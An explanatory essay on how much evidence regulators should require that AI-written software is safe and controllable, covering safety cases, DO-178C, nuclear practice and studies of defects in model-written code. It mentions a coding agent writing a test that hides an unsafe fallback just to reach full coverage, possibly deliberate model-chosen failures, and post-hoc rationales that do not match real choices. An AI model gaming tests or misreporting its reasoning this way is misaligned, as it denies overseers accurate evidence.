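# How much evidence should show that AI-generated software is safe and controllable

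## AI-generated software, safety, control and the burden of proof

AI-generated software is ordinary code, in C, Java or Python for example, that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. The model may have produced it in one go from a prompt, or a coding agent may have built it over many steps. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. The resulting software can run a web shop, but it can also run an infusion pump or an aircraft's braking system, where regulators expect the developer to show that the software is safe before anyone relies on it.

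Engineers disagree about how that duty should change when a model writes the code. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that "vibe coding", or accepting a model's code with minimal review, offers no path to certification under the main aviation, industrial and automotive safety standards, because language models give no formal guarantee that their code is correct. Human programmers give no such guarantee either, so the lack of review is probably the stronger reason for their conclusion. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) discusses a July 2026 post by Robert C. Martin, a well-known writer on clean code, who had stopped reading what his agents wrote and relied on tests and other constraints. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, then noted that reading code never caught every mistake.

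### Fixed code, AI components and systems that keep changing

People who call AI "opaque" may be referring to any of three situations. In the simplest, a developer asks a model to write the routine that turns a prescription into a pump rate, checks it and ships it as version 1.0. The product contains fixed code, and the model plays no further part. In the second, a trained model runs inside the product, such as the image classifier a robot uses to detect people, and the model's behaviour comes from training data. In the third, a coding agent keeps changing a live system, for example by adding new code to a hospital's scheduling service every night.

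Standards bodies already draw part of this distinction. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) is a technical report on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its example classification assigns usage level A to AI that runs in the safety-related system and level B to AI that engineers use only during development. A pump routine written by a model belongs under level B. DIN, the German standards body, has an entry for a planned successor, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. It keeps the division and adds verification to the development uses.

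Most of the familiar complaints about opacity concern AI components. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, contrasts these components with the assumptions behind conventional software assurance. Engineers can normally inspect a design, trace each requirement into the code, find faults by analysis and remove them. With a trained model, they usually have no complete specification, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible camera image. They cannot trace a design decision to a behaviour. They also cannot correct one wrong output in isolation, because retraining may change the outputs for all other inputs.

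| | Fixed code from a model | AI component | Live system that an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert follow the logic? | Yes, given time | Hardly; it lies in learned numbers | Yes, if review keeps pace |
| Does the same input give the same output? | Usually; timing can interfere | Often, once training stops, but similar inputs may get very different outputs | Usually, within one version |
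| Can a full specification exist? | Often | Rarely | Often, but it may change too |
| Does a repair leave other behaviour alone? | Often, and tests can check | No assurance of it | Often, but repairs pile up |
| Do old test results still count? | Until the code or its use changes | Until the model or its surroundings change | Only after a check of each change |

Existing safety standards can apply to only part of a component. ISO/IEC point out that a neural network runs on C++ libraries, which engineers can review under those standards even where no accepted method covers the learned model itself.

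The model that wrote the pump routine is a neural network, so it is opaque in a way that the fixed code is not. Nobody can inspect its reasons for choosing one data type over another or reliably predict what it will write next. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, notes in workshop slides that AI output is probabilistic and so fits badly with tool qualification, the formal evidence that a development tool can be relied on where nobody otherwise checks its output. Engineers qualify a compiler, for example, because they do not intend to read the machine code. A paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what it produces. For model-written code, this means verifying the program text instead of qualifying the model, and the exemption lapses if nobody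 does so. The buyer of a finished product may not know to ask about this verification, since Adelard expect off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code from language models.

Evidence that a live system is safe can also go out of date. ISO/IEC warn that when a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested, and the earlier verification becomes less valid. A coding agent that edits a program creates a milder version of this problem, because a team can read each change and hold it back for testing. But the tests may not catch every fault. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that an agent may implement a behaviour correctly without writing a test for it. A later change that breaks the behaviour then passes the agent's whole test suite.

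### A program that did what its specification required

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Correctness means only that a program meets its specification, so a correct program can still be unsafe.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The accident report, hosted by the University of Bielefeld, records that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until the left gear touched down, the aircraft's automatic systems kept the ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and the thrust reversers locked, because reversers that open in flight can bring an aircraft down. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that the touch was so light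 that the left leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. The textbook *Software Engineering*, in O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, states that the program contained no errors but its specification had left out a rare situation. The software was not the only contributor, as the crew, who had a wind-shear warning, had come in about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed.

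Sion and April's notation shows where the gap lay. Let R be what people need from the system, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the surroundings and P the program. Development succeeds when P ⊨ S (the program satisfies the specification) and S ∧ W ⊨ R (the specification, given the assumptions, secures the need). At Warsaw the first condition held but the second failed, because W in effect included the assumption that a landing aircraft soon presses down on both legs. No amount of testing P against S would have exposed this failure.

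Software is controllable if accountable people can observe it, limit it, stop it, roll it back and repair it in time to prevent harm. The pilots lacked this control during the same nine seconds, when they wanted to brake but the machine still prevented it.

Reliability, the ability to keep performing as required, is also different from safety. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun, which may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert. Fired in a crowded shopping mall, it would be just as reliable but not safe. She also cites the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

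Leveson writes that in hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, she has seen none that came from the faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. If that carries over to AI-generated software, who or what writes the code matters much less than the quality of the requirements. But she traces apparent coding flaws back to inadequate requirements, which leaves few accidents that could count against her claim. Her record also comes largely from decades in which people wrote the code, so it cannot show how many implementation faults would reach deployed software if models wrote it and nobody reviewed it.

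Secure software must also withstand deliberate attacks. A hospital program may return the right record for every legitimate request and still expose the whole database to someone who types a crafted string into the search box. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven popular models and found vulnerabilities in the code of all seven, most of them of critical or high severity. This justifies checking such code for security, but it does not show whether people in the same position would write fewer of these flaws.

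### Faults, failures and the evidence about them

Suppose a model writes software for an infusion pump that stores the volume to deliver, in microlitres, as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. This choice of data type is a fault, meaning a defect in the code, but it has no effect on a 20-millilitre infusion. If a nurse then programs 40 millilitres, the stored number wraps round to −25,536 and the pump stops at once. That wrong behaviour is a failure. A failure mode is a kind of failure described well enough for engineers to look for it, estimate its rate or guard against it, such as "stops without an alarm when the programmed volume exceeds 32.767 millilitres".

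Some standards use these terms differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the part of the 15026 series that defines its vocabulary, describes a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. Under this definition, a failure can lead to a fault, as when a part breaks and leaves a machine disabled. For software, the order in the pump example is more useful.

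The pump's failure is systematic, meaning that the same conditions cause it every time. It can still have a failure rate because the conditions vary. A neonatal ward might never program 40 millilitres, while an adult ward might do so daily. A failure rate therefore means little without an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in real use.

To catch the fault, a tester needs an input above the limit and a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right. A pharmacist's table of prescriptions and expected volumes would work as the oracle. If the model that wrote the routine also calculates the expected volumes, it may repeat its misreading of the prescription format, and the test would then pass despite a wrong dose. This is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate versions or checks fail on the same input.

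Evidence about the pump can be process evidence or product evidence. Process evidence concerns how a team made the software, and includes plans, reviews, staff competence and traceability from requirements to code. One example would be the minutes of a review in which someone asked about the largest permitted volume. Product evidence concerns the finished software, and includes test results, proofs, operating records and reports from static analysers, which examine code without running it and could flag the overflow. British nuclear practice calls for something close to both. Adelard describe its two "legs" as a demonstration of excellence in production, from the first specification to the commissioned system, and an independent assessment of whether the result is fit for purpose.

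The amount of this evidence a developer must supply depends on the software's integrity level, which is based on the harm a failure could cause. The pump's dose routine would get a high level and its screen-brightness setting a low one. Sion and April cite DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, in which such a level determines how much checking is required and how independent it must be.

### Who must show it, and how strongly

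The burden of proof is the duty to show that a claim holds. A manufacturer seeking approval for a pump normally has to show that the pump is safe, and the regulator does not have to prove it dangerous, though a court hearing an injury claim may divide the burden differently. Using a model to write software does not shift the burden onto the model. Seemann imagines a programmer who tells a judge that the AI wrote the bug, and the judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release.

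The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. ISO/IEC/IEEE tie it to reliance, so the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be. This rule applies regardless of who wrote the code, but the same passage also gives novelty and a history of problems as reasons to want such grounds, and novelty almost certainly applies to AI-generated software. Seemann proposes a comparative standard, under which a process run by models need only do better than the human one. Applying that standard requires knowing how well the human process does.

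"AI-generated software needs more evidence" can therefore mean that the regulator requires more confidence, or that it requires the same confidence but each item of evidence is weaker. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds on the claim that the pump doses correctly and wants 99% confidence. Suppose also that each independent item of evidence, such as a passed test campaign, is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Two items give odds of 100 to 1, which is just over 99%. If the regulator raises the standard to 99.9%, the manufacturer needs three. If the standard stays at 99% but each item favours the claim by only 3 to 1, four items give odds of 81 to 1, which falls short, so the manufacturer needs five.

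EASA takes the second kind of position on AI in aircraft systems. It does not want AI to lower safety expectations, and it concentrates on the additional evidence and controls needed to meet them. Sion and April's study of three small services gives a reason to think that model-written code needs similar treatment. The agents' programs were correct, but the agents' own tests were weak evidence of this because they missed planted faults that a separate verifier caught.

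The multiplication of odds also depends on the word "independent". Five test suites that share one misunderstanding are worth little more than one.

### The safety case

A safety case is the usual way to present this evidence to a regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a convincing case that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. ISO/IEC/IEEE describe the wider family of assurance cases, which can concern security or any other property, and define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under that definition, test results don't provide assurance until someone states the claim they are meant to support.

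A claim must be true or false, and "the pump software is safe" is too vague to be either. ISO/IEC/IEEE call for a defined property, limits on its value, limits on the uncertainty, a duration and conditions. For the pump, the claim might be that for as long as version 1.0 is installed, and when the pump is used on adult wards, the delivered volume stays within 5% of the programmed volume in all but one infusion in a million. The argument breaks this claim into sub-claims. One would be that no volume the keypad accepts can overflow the stored number, with the static analyser's report as evidence. The argument must also state its assumptions, such as that the keypad rejects anything above one litre.

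Sion and April adapt the form to coding agents. In their proposal, a human approves the claims and the evidence required for each before any code exists, so that the agent cannot shape the claims to fit what it built. Their illustrative report covers a payment service that must never charge twice when a customer retries. It marks this claim as violated and gives the sequence that produced two transactions. It also lists simultaneous retries on several servers as not verified, a gap that a single pass rate would have hidden.

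ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish between a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and a sound argument, which is valid and has true premises. "These tests would have failed if any dose were wrong; they passed; so every dose is right" is a valid argument. But if one agent wrote both the dose routine and the tests from the same misreading of the prescription format, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound. Writing more tests from that misreading will not make the premise true.

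## Evidence from the development process when a model writes the code

Tests on a finished program can reveal faults, but they rarely show how many remain. Safety standards therefore also call for evidence of how the developer made the program. A team that writes down its requirements, reviews them and tests boundary cases tends to leave fewer faults than one that does none of this. Evidence that a team worked this way increases confidence that its program is sound, including in the parts that no test reached.

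This inference depends on a stable link between how people work and the quality of what they make. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) traces that link in standards to debate among experts in professional and regulatory bodies. By debating what evidence a class of systems needs, the experts construct something like a general safety case for the whole class. They seldom record the argument, so a developer receives a list of required evidence without an explanation of why it is enough. Rushby's slides, *Scientific Certification*, add that this approach works well in fields that change slowly but suits novel methods less well.

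### DO-178C and its objectives

In civil aviation, the list is DO-178C, completed in 2011 as the latest version of a standard that dates from 1982. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, it is an acceptable means of compliance, and an applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems sets that level according to the worst effect a software failure could have. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives these figures:

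| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition, with its own effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set share of the code; tests must cover all requirements |
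| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Independence means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it. Some other published tables put the independence figures three lower at levels A to D. The differences between levels are more certain. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, went through the standard objective by objective. It lists seven new objectives and 13 new requirements for independence from level C to level B, which matches the table.

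Suppose a smoke detector in an aircraft's cargo hold must report smoke within ten seconds. Whoever writes the code must also decide what happens if the sensor stops responding. A plausible choice is to wait two seconds, try three times and then reuse the last good reading. No higher-level requirement specifies this, so it is a derived requirement, and DO-178C requires the developer to pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They might notice that the last good reading before a fire is almost always "no smoke", so if the fire destroys the sensor, the detector will keep reporting that the hold is safe.

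Traceability is meant to reveal such choices. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that at level A the developer must trace every system requirement down through high-level and low-level software requirements to the source code, and every piece of code back up again. Code that traces to no requirement is a certification finding even if it works correctly. The smoke detector's fallback would be a finding until someone wrote it down as a derived requirement and justified it.

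Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, provides a second chance to find code that no requirement calls for. Rushby identifies three purposes of the level A version. It makes the tests thorough. It also forces the requirements to be almost as detailed as the code's branches, because testers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Finally, it exposes code that no requirement reaches. A tester who works only from the ten-second requirement has no reason to simulate a dead sensor, so the fallback branch never runs and the coverage report shows a gap.

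Holloway and Graydon also reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. The main part is that the high-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft needs from the software, and that the executable code satisfies them. A separate "confidence argument" contains the reasons to trust the evidence for this, such as adequate planning, version control, quality assurance and checks on the verification work. Everything that level A, the top level, adds to level B belongs to the confidence argument, so level A requires better grounds for believing the same things about the program.

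Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason for many of DO-178C's objectives. When the committee that wrote the standard tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why. A regulator therefore can't look up which objectives assume that a human writes the code.

### The two legs of British nuclear practice

British nuclear regulation separates the two kinds of evidence more explicitly. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, calls the first kind Production Excellence. It covers sound technical practice under current standards, a quality management system and a test programme that checks every function of the system. People who took no part in specification or design must validate the integrated system before installation.

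The second leg, Independent Confidence Building Measures, normally starts only when the supplier has finished. A team independent of the supplier examines the final product, how it was made and the tests the supplier ran. ONR prefers this team to use different methods, such as a different static analyser. Stronger evidence on one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

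Two of ONR's rules matter especially for code written by a model. If an assessment finds weaknesses in the production process, the operator must apply "compensating activities" aimed at those weaknesses. These activities do not count as independent measures. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is adequate.

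How much is good process evidence worth? Rushby approaches this through a puzzle in aviation practice. Regulators attach failure rates to the levels, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, yet the objectives are all about correctness. He takes up an idea from earlier reliability researchers, that assurance work supports a probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, so for a system that acts on demand:

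P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and use tests to bound the second. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first. Suppose the target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If the assurance work supports a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, tests only have to show a failure rate of at most one in 100 demands. If it supports only a one-in-two chance, tests have to show a rate of at most one in 500, which takes about five times as many failure-free runs. Rushby presents the formula as a sketch, since a full treatment must justify assessing the two factors separately.

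He bases his estimate for aviation on reported incidents and the large amount of testing that aircraft undergo. He suggests that level A work under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, may have left about a one-in-10,000 chance of imperfection, a useful level of assurance but far from one in a billion.

### What remains when the author is a model

ONR expects operators to demonstrate the competence of the people involved. For a human engineer, the evidence is qualifications, training and past projects. This evidence also applies to new work because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who has built a sound fire-protection controller probably knows that sensors fail, and colleagues have a fair idea of where a tired or inexperienced engineer will make mistakes.

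For a model, test scores take the place of an engineer's career record as evidence of competence. In one respect they are better evidence, because a developer can have the same model write a thousand sensor routines and count the faults, which would be impractical with an engineer. But the count applies only to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one kind of task. The competence of the people who set the task and check the result still matters, to the extent that they actually check it. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) accordingly classifies uses of language models in safety engineering by how autonomous the model is, how much its output affects and how easily people can observe that output. An expert can apply much more of her competence to checking a 40-line routine than to checking 40,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight.

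Design rationale is the record of why the author chose one solution over another. If a human wrote the smoke detector's fallback, a design note might say "reuse last reading to avoid false alarms from loose connectors". A reviewer can then see that the author was thinking of loose connectors and overlooked fire. If there is no note, the reviewer can ask the author. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that nobody can ask an AI agent afterwards to explain its decisions. A developer who asks a model anyway will get a fluent answer, but the model produces it anew from the code, and it may not match whatever led to the original choice.

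Much of the engineers' own reasoning can be lost too. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* describes engineers who hold the requirement in their heads, type it as a prompt and lose it when they close the chat window. Jama has an interest in the problem because it sells software for managing requirements, but a team can keep the prompts, the approved specification and the agent's transcript without buying its product. These records show what people asked for and what the agent did, which is more than many human programmers leave behind. Human projects also lose reasoning when engineers forget it or change jobs. The loss from using a model is therefore largest compared with a well-run human project, and there may be none compared with a badly documented one.

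Traceability gives a regulator evidence that someone asked why each piece of code is there. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* cites a literature review that found moderate evidence that traceability improves software quality, though the effect depends heavily on tools and process maturity. A person who links code to requirements by hand can discover, while doing so, a function that no requirement called for. A model can produce a complete set of links in seconds, including a plausible one for such a function. The model's links are still useful, but they are weak evidence until someone checks them.

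Design choices that nobody asked for make this harder. Jama argues that AI tools produce many such derived requirements without recording them, including timeouts, retries, fallback states, error handling and input limits. It gives no figures showing that models do this more often than human programmers, who also choose timeouts without recording them. The clearer difference is volume, since an agent can make hundreds of these choices in the time a person takes to make ten, and the system safety assessors have to consider each one that matters.

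Structural coverage can reveal some of them. If testers work from the requirements, the fallback branch stands out because no test reaches it. But if an agent is told to reach 100% coverage, it can look at the branch and write a test that expects the old reading. The report then shows full coverage and no longer flags the branch. A two-second timeout is even harder to find because it is a number on a line that every test executes.

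The last kind of process evidence is repeatability. A model may give different code when a developer reruns the same prompt, but a human programmer wouldn't write the same routine identically twice either. This variation does no harm if the team archives the source code it tested. Holloway and Graydon explain that DO-178C requires developers to control their compilers and other tools because a different version of a compiler may produce slightly different executable code. A team that treated the prompt as the master copy and regenerated the program for each release would face much larger differences, and would have to verify each release as a new program.

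Regulators want a repeatable process to provide a record from which they can predict the next result. A company that has delivered sound flight software for 20 years with much the same staff and methods has such a record. With a model, the record may no longer predict results whenever the vendor changes the version, and a vendor may withdraw a model within months. Losing access to the model also makes it harder to follow ONR's rule about finding similar errors. If a human engineer misunderstood a sensor, the operator can examine that engineer's other modules and ask how the mistake arose. If a model made the mistake, the operator can search the code for the same pattern and, while the model is still available, run it on similar tasks to see how often the error returns. A model with downloadable weights has an advantage here because the developer can archive it with the code.

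Automation can also strengthen some process evidence. A pipeline that runs and logs the same checks on every change gives firmer evidence that the checks took place than an engineer's signature does. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes a toolchain for car software in which AI tools design, write, test and review the code, conventional static analysis and coverage tools check the results, and people rarely intervene. The proposal is mainly theoretical.

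Developers may not follow the written process, however. Jama cites a Black Duck survey of 785 developers in which a quarter of organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, but developers at most of those organisations reported using them anyway. So a plan in which people write all the code is weak evidence that they did.

### The argument for more product evidence

From these losses one can build a general argument for a heavier burden:

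1. Confidence in conventional software rests partly on process evidence and on knowledge of how people err.
2. Generation by a model weakens both.
3. Testing alone cannot fill the gap at high integrity levels.

So a developer who wants to make the same claim about AI-generated software, with the same confidence, needs further product evidence.

Rushby's account of aviation supports premise 1 as a description of what regulators rely on. Writing before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, he reported that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He credits this partly to DO-178B and partly to circumstances outside the standard's objectives: a small number of experienced companies, a culture of safety, aircraft makers who worked closely with their suppliers, and designs that changed slowly. But he concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the standard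 works, or why. So some of the process evidence regulators collect may contribute little to safety, in which case losing it would matter little.

He also reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors, which resembles Leveson's claim about accidents in general. But he considers DO-178B effective at eliminating implementation defects, so a weaker process might miss coding errors that this costly one now catches.

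Premise 2 is true of only some process evidence. A company could probably satisfy all 71 level A objectives with code from a model, because it could plan the work, control the versions, trace the requirements and have independent people verify the results whether a person or a model wrote the code. But it might lack the unwritten advantages that Rushby describes, such as engineers who know from experience how a cargo-hold sensor fails. A regulator could therefore have less reason for confidence in one developer's software than in another's, even if both submitted equally complete documents.

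Rushby anticipated a similar change for a different reason. Aircraft companies were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of a safety culture, and supervising them less closely. He reasoned that if experience and culture had contributed to the software's safety, certification should focus more on examining the requirements, specifications and code, with the help of tools, and less on the process. This is nearly the same as the numbered argument, with a distant supplier in place of a coding agent, and Rushby made it years before anyone could have had language models in mind.

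How much this evidence weakens also depends on the software's level. Objectives for low-level requirements and source code apply only at level C and above. At level D, the developer must show that the executable program meets its high-level requirements, but the standard requires little examination of the source code. Confidence in behavior the tests don't cover therefore depends more on who wrote the code. An unfamiliar author could make the largest relative difference at this level, although a failure here does little harm.

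DO-178C ensures that software implements its requirements correctly, but relies on a separate process to ensure that those requirements are safe. Holloway and Graydon warn that the standard alone would serve a community poorly if its software developers write their own requirements. This happens when someone tells an agent to "build a smoke detection service" and accepts the specification it drafts. Full traceability from the code to the specification would then show only that the agent's code matched its own specification.

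The other half of premise 2 concerns knowledge of how people err. Reviewers check boundaries, units and rarely used branches most carefully because human programmers have made mistakes there for decades. That knowledge becomes less useful only if models tend to make different mistakes or make them in different places, and only experiments on model-written code can establish whether they do.

On premise 3, ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best reliability that anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system. It says that demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. No practical test campaign could come close to demonstrating aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours.

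Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion needs a qualification, because further product evidence is only one of three options. A developer could restore the missing process evidence by having qualified engineers work through the code, question every derived requirement and write down the reasons. It could also claim less for the software, for example by adding a simple heat sensor with its own alarm, so that the aircraft no longer depends on the smoke routine alone. For a large program, further product evidence may take the least work, because static analysis takes little human time compared with close reading.

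Ordinary code written by a model can be checked by static analysis and, in suitable cases, by proof. AI components mostly lack these options because, as Adelard explains, the complexity of a trained model often limits independent confidence building to black-box tests. Under ONR's provision for compensating activities, weak evidence about production already leads to more work aimed at the weakness, regardless of who or what caused it.

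### The parity reply

Many practitioners think AI-generated software should face no special requirements. Qt Group's *AI-Powered Software Development, Done Right* states that "origin does not change obligation." On this view, every line should follow the same rules, pass the same quality gates and come with the same evidence. Responsibility stays with people and organisations, as Seemann's imagined judge insisted. This position treats lighter requirements for a model's code as reckless and heavier ones as a misunderstanding of what the existing requirements are for.

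Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that compliance with the medical software standard IEC 62304 lies in the evidence and provenance that accompany the code. The consultancy accepts that a language model cannot produce inherently compliant code, but replies that "No code is inherently compliant," including Python typed by an engineer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the documentation, the risk file and the test results, and all of these must accurately describe the program, whoever wrote it.

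According to Innolitics, device makers believed for two decades that the FDA would reject software developed in short iterative cycles instead of one long sequence from frozen requirements through coding to verification. They later expected it to reject programs without a graphical interface and software packaged in containers. The FDA cleared devices of all these kinds. Innolitics takes this to mean that the FDA only ever wanted evidence, whether a company produced it in one long sequence or in short cycles.

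Parity also has a practical advantage. Programmers accept a model's suggestion, change half of it and paste in a function from an old project, so nobody can say who wrote the result. A rule that required extra work for each machine-written line would give developers a reason to hide where their code came from, and the Black Duck survey suggests that some already have one.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusion, since Qt makes a static analyser and Innolitics helps manufacturers obtain clearance. The reply is still right about the duty to verify, but the historical cases show less than Innolitics wants them to. In those cases, teams changed how they organised, packaged or presented software, but people still wrote most of it, so evidence about those people remained useful. The cases cannot show how useful the same evidence is when a model writes the code.

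The same standard can apply to every author even if the same item of evidence carries different weight for each. Suppose, as with the pump, that we start at even odds and want 99% confidence in a claim about the smoke detector. A clean static analysis favours the claim by 5 to 1, an independent test campaign by 10 to 1, and an experienced engineer's design rationale by 4 to 1. If the items are independent, the combined odds are 200 to 1, or about 99.5%. Now suppose that a model wrote the code, and that the rationale it generated afterwards favours the claim by only 1.5 to 1. The odds fall to 75 to 1, or about 98.7%, which is below the threshold. Another independent item worth 2 to 1, such as a separate analysis of every fallback, would raise them to 150 to 1, or about 99.3%, which is enough.

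The figures are invented, and the calculation can also favour the model. If trials showed that a particular model left far fewer faults in sensor routines than experienced engineers do, its code would start at better than even odds and might need less evidence than theirs.

Innolitics' method fits this answer better than its slogan. In its hypothetical example, cardiologists use a model to write a program that detects early heart failure. The consultancy writes the missing requirements, analyses the hazards, and replaces insecure libraries. It then adds a wrapper that rejects bad inputs, catches crashes, and checks that outputs are within expected limits. A careful team might do all this for a human-written prototype of the same quality, so the method is consistent with parity between AI-generated and human-written code. But the extra work makes up for what was missing because of how the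 prototype was made, and Innolitics counts provenance as part of compliance.

A regulator could therefore write the rule without mentioning AI. If a developer cannot show who decided on a fallback and why, it would have to supply evidence from the product that the fallback is safe. The rule would apply equally to a contractor who left no notes.

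## What makes the failures of AI-written code hard to characterise

Engineers call the failures of AI-written code "hard to characterise" partly because models may make different mistakes from people, which would make reviewers' experience less useful. The phrase can mean several things. Engineers may be unable to list the failure modes in advance, or may be able to list them but not know how often or why they occur. The failures may also change with every new model, so that knowledge of earlier models no longer applies. Some may be deliberate, or may appear only under conditions that the model writing the code chose.

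These five claims can be about a program or about the model that wrote it. A finished program is a fixed text, and its failures follow from that text. The model writes many other programs, and researchers can study which kinds of fault appear across them. An auditor approving one infusion pump needs to know about the program inside it, and knowing which faults the model tends to produce helps her mainly by showing her where to look first.

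### Difficulties that belong to AI components

The most pessimistic descriptions of unpredictable failure concern trained models that run inside a product. Adelard write in their report for the British nuclear regulator that such a component in principle fails systematically, like any other software. But nobody can describe the inputs that will make it fail, so they find it more practical to treat its failures as if they were random. They add that the word "fault" is contestable here, because training data shaped the behaviour and no engineer designed it.

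Much of the difficulty comes from inputs that weren't tested, because a trained model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. An image classifier that recognises a person at five metres and at seven may still miss them at six. For this reason, Adelard doubts that testing alone could ever give enough confidence in such a component.

By contrast, a reviewer can work out from the code of the first section's pump routine that it stores every volume up to 32.767 millilitres correctly and that larger ones overflow. One test on each side of that boundary then represents a whole range of volumes. This analysis is harder for a large program, where thousands of boundaries combine and several processes may run at once, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

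Adelard's description fits the model as the author of code. Adelard warns that language models produce plausible but wrong output, and that developers cannot generally eradicate this. A thousand good sensor routines do not guarantee that the next one will be sound. But once the model has written a routine, engineers have code they can check, which a trained image classifier does not give them.

### The kinds of fault that models leave

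In *What is the Difference Between Me and You*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the largest comparison of human and machine code. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 public repositories. For each function, they gave three models the first line and the programmer's short description, and asked each model to write the rest. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5-turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

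Static analysers then searched all the code for defects and security weaknesses. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Defects, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Defects, C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
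| Security, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People did not consistently write code with fewer defects than models did. Qwen, for example, wrote the cleanest Java but the worst Python. People wrote more secure code than the models in Python and Java, but not in C.

The types of finding differ more consistently. In all three languages, the models' code often declared an input and never used it. Unused parameters made up 8% of the defect findings in human C code, 12% in gpt-oss's, 22% in Qwen's and 32% in DeepSeek's. Many of these are harmless leftovers, but a dose routine that accepts the patient's weight and never uses it could be dangerous. Human code had more warnings about tangled control flow. Nearly half of all findings in human Python came from one rule, which flags code that accesses another object's internals, something programmers often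 do on purpose.

Security weaknesses also followed patterns. GPT-3.5-turbo's Python had about six times as many command injection vulnerabilities, which allow user input to run as an operating system command. In C, people wrote more buffer overflows (29,164, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the models) and more high-severity flaws overall. The models wrote more race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

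*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, had already described these habits in 507,044 Python and Java samples. The 2026 study reuses that data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence for those two languages.

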